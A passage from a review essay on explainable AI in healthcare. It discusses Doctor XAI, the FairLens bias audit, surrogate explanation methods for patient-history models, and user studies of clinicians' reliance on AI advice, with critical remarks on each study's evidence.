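Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the objection about individual patients applies mostly to images. A highlighted patch of a scan does not show what the model detected there, whereas an entry in a health record, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning that a doctor can assess. They also argue that hospitals need not choose between validation and explanation, and that explanations might expose an implausible model before anyone spends money on a trial. They largely concede the objection about faithfulness and recommend a simple,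 readable model wherever possible.

Their argument about health records suits Doctor XAI, but Rudin's objection still applies, because a code can have a clear meaning without being the one the model used. They are right that validation and explanation can catch different errors. Comparing Doctor AI with a simple baseline exposed a weakness that no individual rule would have shown. The pneumonia model's error about asthma, on the other hand, was visible in a rule and would not have shown up in a comparison with a baseline.

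### Does an ontology make a tree easier to understand?

Fidelity also doesn't measure whether people can understand the explanation. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues studied this in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (2021). They worked with Trepan, an older algorithm that trains a decision tree to copy a whole model, not just its behaviour near one case. Their version, Trepan Reloaded, uses an ontology to favour tests on more general concepts.

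They showed trees from both versions to 63 volunteers: 34 saw trees about loans and 29 saw trees about heart disease. When the volunteers used a tree to classify a case, they were right 87% of the time without the ontology and 94% with it, and their average time fell from 43 seconds to 24. On a harder task, finding an action that would change the outcome, correct answers rose from 49% to 67%. Fidelity was slightly lower with the ontology, by about 0.1 percentage points for loans and 1.1 for heart disease.

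The volunteers were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers, so the results may not apply to doctors. They also don't apply directly to Doctor XAI, which uses its ontology to generate synthetic patients but still expresses its rules in specific codes. The results suggest that Doctor XAI's rules might be easier to read if they named whole groups of related codes.

The heart disease data are also relevant to Rudin's argument. The neural network was about 95% accurate, the standard Trepan tree 86%, and a tree trained directly on the data 82%. Replacing the network with either tree would have made predictions considerably less accurate, although a more carefully built readable model might have narrowed the gap.

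### Explaining newer models of patient histories

Many newer models of patient histories are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026), Du, Adamek and colleagues built one from a database of 75 million patients, covering medications, procedures and laboratory results as well as diagnoses. They explain its predictions with Integrated Gradients, which moves in small steps from a blank input to the patient's record and adds up how strongly each event affects the prediction along the way.

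Du and colleagues preferred this method to ones that alter the input because its number of steps does not depend on the length of the history. Unlike Doctor XAI, it needs access to the model's internal values. The model treats each of its about 65,000 ICD-10 codes as a separate vocabulary item, and the explanations do not use the tree that connects the codes.

Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *X-FEMR*, also used a surrogate, but replaced the decision tree with a second transformer and used SHAP to score the events that influenced it. Long histories are difficult for decision trees, and those in this study averaged about 2,400 events, compared with about 35 diagnoses per patient in MIMIC-III. The paper's own objection to using trees on health records, that they assume smooth, linear data, is mistaken. Because the surrogate is a transformer, it is a black box too, and the user receives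 scores instead of a rule. This method does not use a disease hierarchy either.

Huang and colleagues judge their explanations partly by the share of influential events that doctors already recognise as relevant, and report a ratio of 0.3. Du and colleagues likewise point to agreement with known risk factors. Such agreement is reassuring about the model but is a poor measure of the explanation, because an accurate explanation of a flawed model should include factors that doctors find strange.

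*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) describes another approach, which breaks a patient-history model's internal activity into separate features. These range from detectors for single codes in the first layer to broader clinical concepts in deeper layers. The concepts come from the network itself, whereas Doctor XAI takes its disease groups from ICD-9.

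The closest recent counterpart to Doctor AI's task is in *Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research* (2026), where language-model agents forecast the diagnosis codes of a patient's next admission. The system writes its explanation in a separate step, after it has fixed its predictions. This explanation may be easier to read than a list of codes and thresholds, but even if it is plausible, it need not match how the system reached its forecast. Doctor XAI's tree at least has to reproduce the black box's predictions, so researchers can measure how well it does so.

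## What happens when auditors and healthcare workers use the explanations?

In 2021 Pedreschi and his co-authors built Doctor XAI into a tool that checks a model for bias before a hospital adopts it. In 2022 they showed Doctor XAI's explanations to healthcare workers who were estimating patients' risk of a heart attack.

### Auditing a model for bias

*FairLens* (Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit that a hospital can run on software it cannot inspect. The audit is meant for someone like the head of IT at a large hospital, who understands both data and healthcare. The auditor needs the hospital's past records and permission to send the software as many patient histories as necessary.

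FairLens first groups the patients by age, ethnicity, gender and type of insurance, a rough sign of income. The model never receives these attributes, so any difference between groups must come from the patient histories. For every visit after a patient's first, FairLens has the model predict the diagnoses from the earlier visits.

Each group then gets a disparity score, which measures how far the mix of predicted diagnoses is from the mix the hospital recorded. The score is a Wasserstein distance, roughly the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other. Because the score is calculated over a whole group, individual errors can cancel out. If the model predicts heart failure for a patient who doesn't have it and misses it in another patient in the group who does, the group's mix stays the same.

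The auditor picks a group with a high score, and FairLens lists the three diagnoses the model over-predicts most and the three it under-predicts most. The auditor chooses one of these errors, and Doctor XAI produces a rule for each affected patient. A second algorithm, GlocalX, merges the rules into a smaller set, which FairLens turns into sentences.

In the published example, Panigutti and colleagues trained Doctor AI on MIMIC-IV and treated it as if it were a vendor's software. They used 8,739 held-back patients to represent the records of a hospital that had bought it. Both sets of patients came from the same Boston hospital, so the example could not show whether an audit would catch software trained on a very different population. Detecting such software is one of the team's main reasons for auditing.

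Asian patients over 65 were among the groups with high scores, with 286 visits and a disparity of 0.88 on a scale where the worst group scored 1. Heart valve disorders, which can require surgery, made up a share of the model's predictions for this group that was 0.7 percentage points lower than their share of the group's recorded diagnoses. The model missed the disorder in 19 patients. Doctor XAI produced 19 rules with an average of ten conditions each, and GlocalX reduced them to five rules with an average of eight.

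One rule covered 13 of the 19 patients and had a single condition, that the patient had no diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) at their last visit. This is medically plausible because atrial fibrillation and valve disease often occur together, and the model may have used one as a clue to the other. Another rule covered five patients and had eleven conditions, including a rare lymphoma, a history of breast cancer and a do-not-resuscitate order. It is hard to believe that five of the 19 patients met all eleven. The team counted a rule as covering anyone whose record did not violate it, and applying that test loosely might explain the number.

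Even the simpler rule does not explain the bias, because many patients of every ethnicity have no atrial fibrillation at their last visit. An auditor would need to know whether the model misses valve disorders more often in older Asian patients than in other people with similar histories, and the example does not make that comparison. The disparity could also be due to chance. The team examined 340 overlapping groups and flagged those whose disparity was higher than in 95% of random samples of the same size. About 17 groups would pass that test even if age, ethnicity, gender and insurance made no difference.

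A second experiment gives better evidence for the scoring step. The team removed 90% of the patients whose insurance was listed as "Other" from the training data, then compared the resulting model with one trained on a representative sample of the same size. Groups with that insurance moved from second to first in the average disparity ranking. Recall for the top ten predictions was nearly the same (0.449 against 0.454), so someone doing an ordinary accuracy check could easily have missed the problem. The team did not test whether an auditor could have found the cause from the explanations, and it left trials with expert users to future work.

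### An experiment with 28 healthcare workers

For *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (2022), Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues recruited 31 healthcare workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They kept 28 in the analysis: 20 nurses, five doctors, a healthcare assistant, a dietetic assistant practitioner and an ambulance call dispatcher.

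Each participant read a patient history and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the patient would soon have a heart attack. They then saw Doctor AI's advice and gave a second estimate. Everyone did this for two similar patients, with the advice alone for one and with an added explanation from Doctor XAI for the other. The team randomised which version came first.

The screen showed each visit as a set of dots, one per diagnosis, and participants could hover over a dot to read its description. In the version with an explanation, blue dots marked conditions that mattered to the prediction, and grey dots marked those that did not. Yellow dots marked conditions the patient did not have but that, according to the display, would have changed the advice. A short written summary appeared under the advice.

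The yellow dots make a rule's absent conditions seem to show more than they do, because adding one of those conditions to the real patient's history might not change the black box's prediction.

The main measure was the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that a person moves:

`weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|`

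Doctor AI's advice was always that the patient would have a heart attack, which the team coded as 100. A weight of 0 means the person did not move, and 1 means they adopted the advice completely. A nurse who moved from 40 to 58 covered 18 of the 60 points between 40 and 100, for a weight of 0.3. The team had to exclude two people who started at 100, because the formula would have divided by zero. The formula also ignores direction, so a nurse who moved away from the advice, from 40 to 22, would also score 0.3.

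The median weight participants gave the advice was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without one (p = 0.002), so at least half of them ignored the advice when it came alone. Although the explanation affected behaviour, the questionnaires showed no significant difference between the two versions in stated trust (p = 0.881), the change in confidence after the advice (p = 0.869) or intention to use the system (p = 0.076). With only 28 participants, the study could easily have missed modest differences.

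In written comments, 15 participants were positive about the version with an explanation and 11 about the version without. When they saw the advice alone, 54% asked for an explanation, but many were then dissatisfied with the one they got. A 24-year-old doctor had expected the explanation to make the decision easier but found that it slowed the decision down. One nurse said that nurses who disagreed with a doctor's decision to send a patient home could use the tool to justify keeping the patient in hospital, a use the team had not designed for.

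People who rated the explanation more highly also reported more trust in the system (a correlation of 0.77) and more intention to use it (0.67). Panigutti and colleagues suggest that this type of explanation did not suit healthcare workers because its designers built it for debugging. That may be right, but the correlations do not show that a better explanation would raise trust, because people who already liked the system may have rated everything about it more highly.

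### Better judgement or overreliance?

The team chose only patients whose heart attacks Doctor AI had predicted, so all the advice in the experiment was correct and any move towards 100 improved the estimate. A participant who checked the blue dots against their own knowledge could have had the same weight of advice as one who deferred to the computer. The study therefore cannot distinguish better judgement from overreliance (following a system's advice more than its accuracy warrants).

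Panigutti and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They were struck that people relied more on the advice despite thinking poorly of the explanation, and they suggest that automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, might be the reason. A test that included some wrong advice would help to settle this, because a useful explanation should make people follow good advice more and bad advice less, while one that causes overreliance would make them follow both more. The experiment also had no version with a meaningless explanation, so the extra text and colour may have persuaded people regardless of the rule's content.

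In the 2023 co-design article, Panigutti and colleagues report a user study with 41 people that is almost certainly the first study enlarged, so the two results should not count as independent evidence. The task and the payment are the same, several comments reappear word for word, and six more doctors, six more nurses and a paramedic account exactly for the 13 additional people. In the larger sample, the median weight of advice was 0.33 with an explanation and 0.12 without (p = 0.003), a somewhat smaller gap than in the first study. Again, stated trust, confidence and intention to use the system showed no significant difference.

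The article's abstract nonetheless presents the result as evidence that explanations increase users' trust. That claim depends on treating the weight of advice as an implicit measure of trust. The team suggests that participants may not have noticed the explanation's influence on them. This would fit the results, but it would be worrying in a hospital.

### Redesigning the display

The comments led the team to redesign the screen. The main complaints and the responses were:

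| Complaint | Response |
|---|---|
| Too much information at once | Details appear in stages, as the doctor clicks for more |
| Confusing ICD-9 codes | Disease names come first, and codes appear only when the cursor is over a dot |
| Too little explanation in words | A sentence comes before the chart |
| Too little information about the patient | A page of basic demographics comes before the explanation, and the full history comes last |
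| No sign of how reliable the advice is | No change, because Doctor AI did not provide this |

In the new version, a doctor starts with a page of cards, each showing a patient's name and risk of a heart attack. Clicking a card brings up the patient's demographics, and another click brings up the explanation as a sentence. The doctor can then open a chart of only the relevant diagnoses, followed by the complete history with its grey dots.

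A new interface could not meet some requests. Participants wanted symptoms, test results and family history, but Doctor AI used only diagnosis codes. One participant wanted the system to recommend next steps, which neither Doctor AI nor Doctor XAI was built to do.

Ten members of the team compared the old and new screens using a standard usability checklist and preferred the new one. None had a medical background, and one found the terminology too technical. The team acknowledges that healthcare professionals would need to test the redesign to determine how it affects trust or decisions. The term "co-design" also overstates the healthcare workers' role, since they commented on a finished prototype and had no part in developing the method behind it.

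### What happens when the advice is wrong

The strongest recent evidence on wrong advice comes from two experiments on skin disease in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Medicine*. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who had argued against relying on explanations for individual patients, co-wrote the paper.

In the first experiment, 623 members of the public looked at photographs of moles and decided whether each was a melanoma. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or a plain-language explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can analyse images.

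Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help, but the average hides two opposite effects:

| Display | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Plain-language explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Overreliance would produce this pattern, and an experiment with only correct advice would have measured only the benefit. The plain-language explanation still had the best overall result because the AI was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate system, that explanation would do worse than the prediction alone once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

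In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without help, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' medical expertise.

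That conclusion needs some caution, because the doctors were right only about one time in nine, and wrong advice could have influenced them without lowering their scores much. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task supports the conclusion better. A larger share of the students than of the doctors were right only when the AI was right.

Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. They gained an average of 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with the plain-language explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.268). One benefit of the explanation was that doctors' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without AI.

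More doctors deferred completely to the AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. The increase was largest with the plain-language explanation, at 19 percentage points. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders, but Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The 2022 heart attack experiment used that order. The redesigned Doctor XAI interface instead shows each patient's predicted risk on the opening page and highlights high risks before the doctor has read anything about the patient.

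These results may not carry over directly to Doctor XAI. A photograph is different from a patient history, and GPT-4V wrote its explanations to support another model's prediction, without a surrogate trained to copy that model. But a busy nurse cannot tell from a screen how faithfully an explanation reflects the model, and the redesign moved towards plain sentences, the format that members of the public followed most readily even when it was wrong.

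Other studies with clinicians have had mixed results. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) found in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* that dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with explained predictions than with unexplained ones. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues in which explanations sometimes raised clinicians' trust, sometimes had no effect and sometimes lowered it. Clear, short and clinically relevant explanations tended to raise trust.

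### What hospital staff want from an explanation

*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of hospital staff's views, published between 2020 and 2024. Only four looked at tools already in use. Staff mostly used explanations to check whether a prediction made sense, and they were more willing to accept a prediction that agreed with what they already knew. This could protect them from bad predictions, but also lead them to dismiss correct ones that were surprising.

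Staff in several of the studies worried about overreliance, especially among less experienced colleagues. These are opinions, and the review did not measure how often staff followed wrong advice.

Many of the complaints resemble those about Doctor XAI. Staff had little time to study a complicated display, and four of the five studies that specifically described SHAP reported that people had difficulty with its plots or values. Staff wanted a brief overview with more detail on request, which supports the staged design of the new Doctor XAI screen. Cardiovascular professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* suggested something similar, although they liked SHAP as the overview. When a case was less clear, they wanted the option of opening "what-if" explanations, which show how a different patient record would change the prediction.

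The evidence on written explanations conflicts. Participants in the Doctor XAI study asked for more text, so the team put a sentence first. But Van Dort and colleagues advise against presenting critical data as narrative text, because staff in two of the studies preferred tables or graphs. These preferences don't establish which format leads to better decisions. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues examined 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) and concluded that researchers had still not sufficiently tested the practical value of explanations in real settings.

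Staff in half of the studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed also wanted information they could act on. One participant pointed out that nobody can do anything about a history of hypertension. Doctor XAI's rules list only diagnoses that a patient has or hasn't had, so a nurse may learn why the model predicts a heart attack without learning what might prevent it.
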